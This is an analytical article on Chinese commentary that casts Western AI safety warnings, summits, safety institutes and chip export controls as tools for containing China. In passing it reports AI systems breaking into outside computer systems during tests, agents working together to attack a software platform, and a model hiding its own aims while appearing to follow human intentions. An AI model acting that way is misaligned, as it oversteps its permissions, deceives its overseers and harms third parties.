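# Chinese portrayals of Western AI safety discourse as a tool of containment

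## The summits, institutes and export controls in dispute

Many Chinese officials, state media outlets and scholars argue that Western warnings about advanced artificial intelligence help the United States stay dominant and give it grounds for restricting China. They say the same of the institutes and summits that governments have built around those warnings. Some believe Americans designed the warnings for this purpose, while others claim only that the warnings have this effect. Both views can be called the containment reading.

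An exchange in September 2026 shows a typical form of the charge. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the essay also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and called for continued restrictions on selling China cutting-edge chips. The next day Global Times, a mass-market state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

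### Summits and institutes

Frontier AI risk means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over the systems. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that scientists everywhere disagree about how likely the worst of these harms are and how soon they could happen.

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on these risks at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other governments. The declaration called for international cooperation but, as Sheehan notes, placed no new requirements on its signatories. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025.

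Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI for serious risks, at the Bletchley summit. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three functions for them: technical research, testing models before companies release them, and guidance for industry and government. The American institute tested models by agreement with their developers.

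At the Seoul summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network to link the institutes. Its first members were nine countries and the European Union. China was not included, and its self-described counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates only from February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS, a US think tank, listed "an opportunity to extend U.S. leadership in global AI governance" among the reasons the network mattered. CSIS does not set government policy, but Chinese critics who say the institutes serve American leadership can cite Americans who recommend them for that reason.

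### Chips, lists and distillation

Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, mainly citing military uses. It has revised the rules several times since. Chips are a convenient target because training a frontier model requires a very large number of them and few companies can make them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

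American exporters need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, and Chinese writers often date the containment campaign from about then. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), which introduces an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, treats Huawei as the emblematic case and the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy (strict controls on a short list of technologies) as the next escalation.

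Distillation means training one AI model on the answers a stronger one gives to a large number of questions. The developer does not need access to the stronger model's inner workings. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. According to ABC News, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

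Washington has also restricted finished models. Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, that in June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide. Wang and Zhang see Cold War tactics in this. But the order covered British and Japanese nationals as much as Chinese ones, so it is a poor example of a policy aimed at China. It better illustrates Washington's readiness to treat AI models as security goods.

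### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security, so English translators have to choose between them. In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked, "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障". The official English version, Xi (2026), in *Full text*, reads "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The newsletter Sinocism's bilingual edition, Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" The Chinese sentence permits both readings, but an English reader will take the first translation as a question about protecting a country or a network from its enemies, and the second as a question about whether the algorithm itself will do harm.

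Context sometimes shows what "anquan" means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI anquan. The clause appears near passages on food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. They addressed AI-generated content in another section.

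In other documents, anquan plainly includes politics. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued standards in March 2025 that list 31 AI anquan risks. According to the China Media Project, the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". A Chinese company that promises to test its models for anquan may therefore be promising to look for dangerous capabilities, forbidden opinions, or both.

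"Controllable" (可控), which often appears beside anquan in official texts, is nearly as broad. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower, and Arcesati knows of no earlier speech in which Xi applied it to AI specifically.

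The ambiguity of anquan also affects how Chinese readers understand Western statements. The word appears in the Chinese term for "national security" and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, so a reader in Beijing can take "AI safety institute" to imply a security policy without mistranslating it.

### Containment, overextension and discourse power

In Chinese commentary, containment (遏制) means a deliberate American policy of holding back China's development. It is broader than the Cold War strategy of the same name, which aimed to stop the spread of Soviet power. *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (Cai and Wang 2025), an article on the "warlike" turn in American technology policy, lists the instruments of containment as export controls, screening of inbound and outbound investment, market closures, limits on scientific exchange, and technology alliances. It attributes the policy to American fear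 of losing hegemony.

*瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), Beijing Daily's Chinese version of the Global Times commentary on Amodei, calls his safety proposal containment. Its argument rests on the order of his steps. The United States would first widen its lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on distillation and guarding its models against theft, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown with China, on conditions. The commentary also grants that AI has brought a real danger of loss of control and calls this a problem for all humanity. A critic can therefore accept that the risk is real and still argue that Americans are using it to contain China.

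Overextension of security (泛安全化) is the charge that a government relabels ordinary trade or technology as a security threat to restrict it. Xi made a diplomatic version of the charge in his speech, calling for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) placed that line in the context of the American-led restrictions, the obvious target, though Xi named no country. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the charge against American laboratories, arguing that they called a widely accepted technique a "national security threat".

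Discourse power (话语权) is the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an issue, and so to shape the rules that follow. The last character can mean either "power" or "right", so the phrase also suggests a right to be heard. The countries with the most advanced models and the best testing laboratories will write most of the rules if the world discusses AI chiefly as a source of catastrophe, while poorer countries and their suppliers gain a larger say if it discusses AI chiefly as a means of development. China's own candidate to host that discussion is the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement governments signed in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance.

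### Which Chinese speakers carry authority

Foreign headlines often present the words of whichever outlet reacted first as coming from "China". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), a guide based on the work of the analysts Alice Miller and Michael Swaine, ranks official comment by the speaker's place in the institutional hierarchy, not by how fierce the words are.

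Leaders' speeches and the party leadership's formal documents show the agreed line, and a new phrase in one of them is evidence that the line has changed. They are much weaker evidence of what regulators will do next, and a speech to foreign delegations is also diplomacy. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, left open whether Xi's new attention to safety was "strategic or opportunistic".

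Ministry spokespeople rank next. They give the government's position on the day, usually in answer to a reporter, and what they leave out can be informative. When a journalist asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun did not name Amodei or mention containment. The Associated Press reported that Guo condemned "fearmongering". The Chinese wording, given in the state news agency Xinhua's report *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), is closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds", which is slightly milder.

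An editorial in People's Daily speaks for the party's Central Committee, while signed pieces carry less weight. Articles in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, show which arguments are in favour. Foreign readers tend to confuse the newspaper with its website. On 14 September People's Daily Online carried Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which an expert calls Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The article does not have the authority of a People's Daily editorial.

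Global Times is a commercial subsidiary of People's Daily, and Miller says nothing in it is meaningfully authoritative. That may be slightly too strong, since the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* says that the propaganda system has used the newspaper to send deliberately vague signals. According to the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss in The China Project, Global Times does show the domestic pressure the government allows and the bounds of acceptable debate. The "Cold War playbook" line is therefore good evidence that Chinese newspapers are allowed to say such things, but not that Xi believes them.

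State-linked think tanks and laboratories are close to policymakers but do not make policy. The industry ministry, for instance, relies on its own research academy, CAICT, for technical work behind AI rules, so CAICT's reports can offer clues to what officials are drafting, but they do not commit the ministry. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan warns anyone who meets people from such institutions abroad that those best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power at home, while more powerful people often have little experience of foreigners.

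University scholars set out the argument in full. Cai and Wang acknowledge funding from the National Social Science Fund, which suggests that the state approves of the topic but does not make their conclusions official. Natural scientists matter because they sit on the government's advisory bodies and, in Sheehan's judgement, often have more influence on policy than their American peers. One of them, Wen Gao, has led a Politburo study session on AI. Their statements are evidence of what Chinese experts think and what leaders are likely to hear, though leaders may still put growth first.

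Online commentators have the least authority. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who likened Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and the post was still up five days later. This suggests that the sentiment has support among engineers and that censors tolerate it, but not that officials ordered anyone to express it.

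The ranking reflects authority to speak for the state, not sincerity. A scientist's technical paper may be better evidence than a leader's speech of whether Chinese experts fear loss of control.

### The same suspicion in both directions

Western and Chinese critics each suspect the other side's participants in safety dialogues of serving their state. Both suspect co-optation, in which a state uses a safety dialogue or institution for purposes other than safety.

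On the Western side, the China Media Project warns that the party's goals place "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists". It found that ten of the seventeen companies behind a Chinese AI safety pledge of December 2024 had also helped with the regulator's standards on political content. Other critics go much further. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that allies of the US technology industry attacked the American senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites firmer evidence of covert Chinese activity. OpenAI found that actors in China had used its models for apparent influence operations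 on American AI debates, though this finding does not concern the two scholars.

According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China, and often miss the sincere conviction and infighting on the American side. One Chinese acquaintance who is well read in AI research could hardly accept Zhang's account of Amodei's reasoning, which is that democracies should lead in a decisive technology and that export controls follow from this.

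Both suspicions assume that if a warning suits a government, the person giving it must be working for that government's ends. Warnings often do suit a government, but the conclusion does not follow, because a sincere scientist and a state's agent could give the same talk. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who directs the speaker or whether the speaker also asks for things that would disadvantage their own side.

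By that test, both suspicions have some basis. Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before they can legally launch it in China, so the state's hold over Chinese developers is documented. Amodei asked for safety cooperation and chip restrictions in the same essay, so Chinese critics did not have to guess that the two were connected. But he also asked American companies to slow down, which would hardly be necessary if the only aim were to hold China back.

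## The case that safety warnings serve to contain China

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, suited the containment reading unusually well because it openly stated the purpose of its proposed restrictions on China. Amodei (2026) believed that, if companies and the US government carried them out well, the restrictions "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times quoted that sentence two days after the essay was published.

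### The reactions of September 2026

Chinese commentators were already alarmed. On 9 September Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times with a large following, wrote in *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* that the United States was in an unprecedented panic. He pointed to events of the previous few days. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that nothing else would matter if China won in AI. Three security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. A deputy director of the CIA had announced wider spying on China, with private AI firms among the legitimate targets. Hu also cited a Washington think tank that, in his account, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach human-level AI first. He advised China's leading AI researchers not to travel to America for a while. Chinese readers encountered Amodei's essay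 against this background, though none of it concerned runaway AI.

The Global Times commentary of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Beijing Daily's Chinese text, the essay's "true purpose" is to use technical barriers and a monopoly over rules to contain Chinese AI, protect Washington's dominance and keep China out of global AI governance. The commentary also linked the essay to "Pax Silica" (硅和平), an American initiative that it described as excluding China. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported the central charge in English, that the agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". The commentary ends with a practical objection that does not depend on motives. It argues that China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so cutting it off would raise the risk of loss of control everywhere and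 make a slowdown self-defeating.

The foreign ministry was more restrained. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo replied, Wu and Cao reported, that AI concerns the wellbeing of humanity and that all parties should keep it open and inclusive. He said that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He did not say the risks were invented, and he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. His answer left the government free to discuss one later, which was prudent ten days before Xi was due to meet President Trump.

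The experts whom Global Times interviewed that week disagreed about what was driving Amodei. Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms policy, saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance said Amodei wanted to cut Chinese companies off from American technology because cheap Chinese open models threatened Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought the "China threat" story served both American geopolitics and company valuations. Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

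Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, focused on policy rather than Amodei's character. Quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin warned that AI governance "should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". Xin also complained that Washington was so preoccupied with containing China that it risked neglecting safety and long-term risks. This second complaint does not quite fit the usual charge that the American government talks about safety in order to compete, because it describes a government that neglects safety in order to compete.

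### The argument in five steps

No single commentator sets out the whole argument. Put together from their various pieces, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries real dangers, and all countries share them.
2. The remedies that Americans propose nevertheless fall on China.
3. Americans judge the same conduct by who engages in it, accepting from the United States what they call a threat from China.
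4. A slowdown that begins after China has lost access to advanced chips would fix the present ranking of countries.
5. The purpose of the remedies is therefore dominance.

Chinese commentators who make this case admit that the dangers are real. Chen's report for Global Times listed recent American disclosures as facts: four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, noted that nearly everyone he knew who used the AI agent OpenClaw kept it on a separate computer, for fear that it would steal their bank passwords. Even the head of China's Ministry of State Security, according to ABC News, had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Admitting the dangers answers any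 charge of complacency. It also strengthens the argument, because if everyone faces the same danger, a remedy that weakens one party in particular needs a special justification.

Only some of the essay's remedies would fall on China. The Global Times commentary concentrates on the restrictions. Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report on how American arguments about slowing down always bring in China, gives a fuller account. Amodei wanted companies to accept outside safety assessments first, then leading companies in democracies to agree on common standards, and only afterwards governments with different political systems to coordinate. The early stages, which Global Times left out, would bind American laboratories.

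But the Guancha report also points to an asymmetry that remains on the fuller reading. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. The American burden is therefore limited, while the restrictions on China have no matching limit. A Chinese reader can fairly object to that while accepting that Americans would bear some of the burden.

Xie Hui's *“中国AI威胁论”：借安全之名行排他之实* (2026), roughly "The 'China AI threat': practising exclusion in the name of security", makes the fullest case about double standards. Xie works at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. The essay, dated 30 September, discusses Amodei's claims and a Reuters report suggesting that China was preparing humanoid robots for war. Xie accepts that military AI carries serious risks, but objects to the reasoning that any Chinese advance "may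 have military uses", so it threatens security, so others should restrict it. Xie points out that Reuters had found no evidence of armed humanoid robots in active Chinese units, and had reported that the US Army was exploring militarised humanoids too. Xie adds that Anthropic works with American security agencies and that Trump had just announced plans for an "AI force". Xie then asks whether a technology should be judged dangerous by how people use it or by who owns it.

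An American official could answer that ownership matters, since governments have reasons to worry more about a missile in a rival's hands than in an ally's. That answer works for weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, where the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. It works much less well for loss of control, where by definition nobody's orders have any effect. Xie's question is therefore hardest to answer for the risk that Western safety advocates take most seriously, although nearly all of Xie's examples are military.

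Chinese state media had turned the same complaint into a negotiating demand a month earlier. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that "substantive" talks could begin only after Washington showed that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account also wanted negotiators to separate genuine threats from competition. These demands are useful for analysis because one can check whether the United States has met them.

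Another part of the double-standard complaint concerns access to American models. On 8 July 2026 the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, ran a commentary by Hu Dingkun (2026), *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (Who is the real "super-villain" of global AI?), after a US congressman had called China the super-villain. Hu argued that Washington was restricting the release of advanced models in the name of safety to create an artificial "technology gap" (技术鸿沟), which would let the United States keep its lead and use the best tools first. His examples were the June order that stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which at first only government-vetted partners could use. Citing the Financial Times, he wrote that the US National Security Agency was meanwhile using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks. He contrasted this with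 Chinese models, which anyone may use.

A government invites suspicion when it hacks with a tool that it withholds from others. Still, it may be reasonable not to give everyone, at home or abroad, access to a model that can break into networks. The restriction looks like safety policy if officials chose the "trusted partners" for their security practices, but Hu Dingkun has a case if they chose mainly by nationality. The order also shut out America's allies, so his own label for the policy, "America First", fits better than "containment" would.

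Simple arithmetic helps in assessing the claim that a slowdown would lock in the ranking. Hu Xijin reports an estimate that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic described a preferred future in which the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. Suppose that chip restrictions widen the gap from six months to twelve, and that both countries then agree to work at half speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but China now needs 24 months, not twelve, to reach the level that American models had on the day of the agreement. An equal slowdown would lengthen the wait for the country that is behind, and the wait would be longer still if restrictions had already widened the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press what question this raises for Beijing: if Washington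 wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Any pause favours whoever is ahead when it begins, and China is ahead of nearly every country except the United States. This advantage doesn't show that a slowdown is a trick, but it does mean that countries would need to bargain over the terms, perhaps with chips or access to models offered in exchange.

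The argument is weakest in its conclusion about purpose. Guancha's reporter describes the American technology world as afraid that AI will run out of control and equally afraid that China will overtake it. Someone with both fears would write roughly what Amodei wrote. The earlier steps give good reason to believe that safety was not his only aim, which he admits, but they do not show that it was a cover for the other aim. Chinese commentators disagree on whether it was.

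### Pretext, exploitation or effect

Commentators use the same slogans to make three different charges. The first is that the risk is a pretext for containing China. The second is that the concern is sincere but someone exploits it. The third is that safety measures hold China back, whatever anyone intended. Each charge needs different evidence, but commentators often switch between them within a single article.

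The Global Times commentary treats safety as a pretext. Its writers accept that AI is dangerous but deny that the danger explains the essay. The state broadcaster makes a similar argument in CCTV News' *美国筑起AI墙* (2026), on the American "AI wall", which says that Washington uses "security" as an excuse while seeking a monopoly. In it, Shen Yi of Fudan University argues that American politicians want to monopolise AI and computing power in order to monopolise knowledge, wealth and power in turn. Hu Dingkun also treats safety as a pretext, as do the Science and Technology Daily reporters who attribute Anthropic's May paper to a different motive, commercial anxiety.

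Showing that the warnings are a pretext would require evidence that the speakers do not believe them. This could be internal correspondence, or a pattern in which the warnings appear whenever a restriction on China is up for decision and disappear whenever they would cost American companies money. Guancha quoted a test of this kind from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. On 30 November Anthropic did so to a degree. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026) reported to Chinese readers that the company had put off training its newest model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Six weeks is short and proves little about anyone's convictions, but a company that was only pretending would not have needed to delay at all.

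Hu Xijin makes the clearest case that a sincere concern about AI safety is also being put to other uses. He writes that he respects the Chinese technologists who take Amodei's essay at face value, and that he believes Amodei does want to remove the danger. But he calls the slowdown "two birds with one stone" (一箭双雕) because it would both help prevent loss of control and hold back a competitor that Anthropic cannot beat on price. He argues that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so people have to ask how Washington might use an appeal for restraint. Hu ends the column by accusing Amodei of harbouring dark things incompatible with science, an accusation that the rest of the column does not support.

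Xie's essay explains more carefully how exploitation could work without any plot. Despite its accusatory title, the essay mostly describes a self-reinforcing process in which a story about security gives reasons for restricting Chinese technology, and the restrictions make the story look more necessary. Xie fears that security could change from a principle for managing risk into a tool of exclusion.

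To show that safety warnings are being exploited, a critic would have to find officials who already wanted a restriction for other reasons and then used a warning to justify it. September 2026 offered little evidence of this, because leading politicians brushed the warnings aside. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed those warning about AI as "very negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. The charge could still hold if Washington ignores safety concerns when they would restrict American companies and cites them when they would restrict Chinese ones, but a critic would need examples of both.

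Xin comes closest to the charge about effects, because a warning that governance should not "lock in" advantages can be true even if everyone involved means well. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose blog post compared Anthropic's control of AI to Hitler's getting the bomb, also focuses on outcomes. In the passages Zhang translated, he imagines one future of shared abundance and another in which a few companies keep the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. He proposes supplying the most advanced AI to everyone, cheaply and openly. On that view, it hardly matters whether a company restricts access out of greed or caution.

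This version requires the least evidence about motives and the most about results. One would need to estimate how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the restrictions, and how much of the restriction resulted from safety arguments. The critics' claims about results conflict. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Chen quoted alongside Xin, says that American measures will not constrain China's progress, and the CCTV commentary devotes a section to the worldwide success of Chinese models despite the restrictions. If the measures do not constrain China, their effect is not containment. Hu Xijin's position is more defensible. He says that China has nearly kept up with the United States despite having far less computing power, in which case restrictions could be slowing China without stopping it.

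These three claims call for different responses. If the warnings are a pretext, negotiating about the risk is pointless, because the Americans do not care about it. If others are exploiting a sincere concern, Chinese and American scientists could work together while keeping politicians at a distance. If the problem is the warnings' effects, a better bargain over chips and access would largely fix it.

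### How the charge changed after 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories everywhere to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories, Musk among them, proposed no measures against any country. In a DoNews column of 16 September 2026, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, the commentator She Zongming looks back on the letter without suspicion. He thinks it was premature, because few people yet understood what AI agents could do, and that little came of it. He thinks differently about the warnings of 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had worked together in July to attack the software platform Hugging Face. A recollection three years later is weak evidence of what Chinese readers thought at the time. The letter did, however, give critics fewer grounds for suspicion. They could argue that a pause would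 preserve OpenAI's lead, since no Chinese company had matched GPT-4, but not that the signatories had asked for China to be held back.

In 2023, the Chinese government complained more about restrictions and exclusive clubs than about safety warnings. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued that October, endorsed safe and controllable AI while opposing technological monopolies and groupings that obstruct other countries' development. It expressed both concern about AI risk and resentment of American restrictions, without using either to explain the other. Hu Dingkun still cites the initiative as proof that China led on governance.

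In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Six weeks later the People's Daily editor Ding Gang attributed Western alarm to fear of losing technological leadership in his Global Times column *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025). He compared the restrictions on China with CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the socialist bloc during the Cold War, and predicted that they too would end up in a museum. He was addressing warnings about Chinese military power and did not discuss loss of control over AI, so his column is only a forerunner of the September 2026 argument.

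Six months later, in September 2025, the dispute turned to a particular company when Anthropic barred Chinese-owned firms from its services, saying they might help hostile armed forces and intelligence agencies. Li Meng (2025) covered the news for the Chinese edition of Global Times in *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, whose headline begins "Commercial hype!" China's foreign ministry objected to turning technology and trade into political weapons. Li also reported an Anthropic executive's statement that the ban would cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue, which counts against the headline's claim that it was hype.

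By the summer of 2026, commentators had a fairly complete theory of Anthropic's commercial motives. In May the company had published a paper recommending tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper closer to lobbying than to research. The article noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and that generating 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies bill for) cost dozens of times more with Anthropic than with DeepSeek. It argued that Anthropic was asking the US government to remove a competitor it could not undersell. High prices do give Anthropic a motive, but a company could equally charge them because its customers think its models are better.

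The CCTV commentary in August extended the criticism from one company to a whole industrial policy. It described a routine that Washington had already used on electric cars and solar panels, which was to smear the product, put the maker on a list, and then tighten restrictions. In June the Pentagon had added the robot maker Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, a week after the American chipmaker Nvidia announced a joint robot design with the firm. One of the reasons given was that a Chinese ministry had named Unitree a promising small company. The example fits the complaint about overextension of security, but it has little to do with AI safety, because nobody had claimed that Unitree's robots might escape human control. The Chinese word anquan means both "security" and "safety", so a writer may move from one to the other without noticing.

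By September 2026, Chinese commentators were writing with more confidence, because DeepSeek and its successors let them describe American alarm as the fear of a leader losing ground. Hu Xijin likened American AI to a huge head on an underdeveloped body, and said China's was growing in proportion because ordinary businesses use it. The charge of containment grew sharper partly because Americans had supplied evidence for it. The pause letter had addressed everyone, but Anthropic's paper and Amodei's essay named China and proposed widening America's lead over it.

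### What the commentators borrow from Silicon Valley

Global Times drew much of its case against Amodei's motives from Western sources. It quoted a BBC report that some observers thought his essay was about consolidating control over AI. It also quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei wanted to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. It cited The Atlantic's summary that sceptics regard such warnings as an elaborate sales pitch, and an Associated Press report on the huge stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing.

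She Zongming's column borrows the most and makes the fullest use of what it borrows. Its title refers to a martial arts novel in which rival masters fight over a dangerous manual until the best of them locks it away. She Zongming argues that Amodei cannot play that part because he sells the manual for a living. The column quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called the essay Anthropic's share offering written up as a paper, and reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley accuse the company of regulatory capture. The term, from the economist George Stigler, describes large firms shaping regulation so that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. She Zongming also cites the philosopher Han Feizi, who observed in the third century BC that a carriage-maker wants people to be rich and a coffin-maker wants them to die young, because each wants to sell what he makes and not because the coffin-maker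 is a worse man.

Han Feizi's point applies even if Amodei believes everything he says, because what he sells could have influenced his beliefs. She Zongming therefore treats the warnings as valuable. He disputes a Peking University professor's view that fear of extinction is needless, and calls Amodei's proposal to put outside assessors inside AI companies the best part of the essay. But he finds it hard to accept Amodei's request for Chinese cooperation when Amodei also wants China denied chips.

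The criticism that Global Times borrows does not quite support the newspaper's argument. Palihapitiya and Gurley complain that large firms would gain at the expense of start-ups and open-source developers, most of whom they would expect to be American. If Amodei is doing this, China is one of several victims. Sacks served in an administration that wants to beat China, and Trump rejected a slowdown in the same week. A Chinese writer who quotes such critics relies on people who oppose safety rules partly because the rules might help China catch up.

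The two accounts of motive also conflict, because the more Amodei's warnings stem from concern for Anthropic's share price, the less they look like an American strategy. Liu Shaoshan answers that the warnings can serve both the company and the country, since a firm that the government regards as strategic infrastructure is worth more to investors. That is plausible and explains why Anthropic might welcome a contest between nations, but not why the US government would go along with it. In September the government was arguing with Anthropic over whether to slow down at all.

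When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, InfoQ's report again relied on comments from American users. Its headline translated one wishing that Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another user thought the two companies were exploiting a panic to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China.

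## The complaint that safety institutes and summits exclude China

Some critics make a narrower complaint than the charge of containment, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. They accept that advanced AI is dangerous and should be tested. They object that the United States and its partners are deciding among themselves how to test it, and that everyone else will have to live with the result.

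The fullest statement of this complaint comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a think tank whose founding director, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Writing for the centre, Gao Longxu (2024), in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻*, previewed the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which took place in San Francisco in November 2024 without China as a member.

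Gao takes the danger seriously. The brief notes that OpenAI's o1 model had a "medium" risk rating, partly because it could help someone plan a biological attack, and that in tests it had appeared to follow human intentions while hiding its own aims. Gao thinks red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should be compulsory before a model is used. That is stricter than the voluntary testing the American institute carried out.

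Gao also expects the network to bring some benefits. Countries regulate AI differently, which creates needless technical barriers and makes companies repeat the same checks. If the institutes agreed on common principles and shared test data, experts and equipment, companies working in several countries would spend less on compliance. Gao thinks the most likely outcome is common rules for high-risk uses, such as military systems and critical infrastructure, with more local discretion over ordinary commercial uses.

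### How a shared test becomes a barrier

Gao predicts harm from the same common standards. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies had begun to cooperate at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the San Francisco meeting might bind them more closely. They would test models in the same way, link their laboratories and share information. Their standards would then serve as rules within the group and as a "technical barrier" (技术屏障) to countries outside it.

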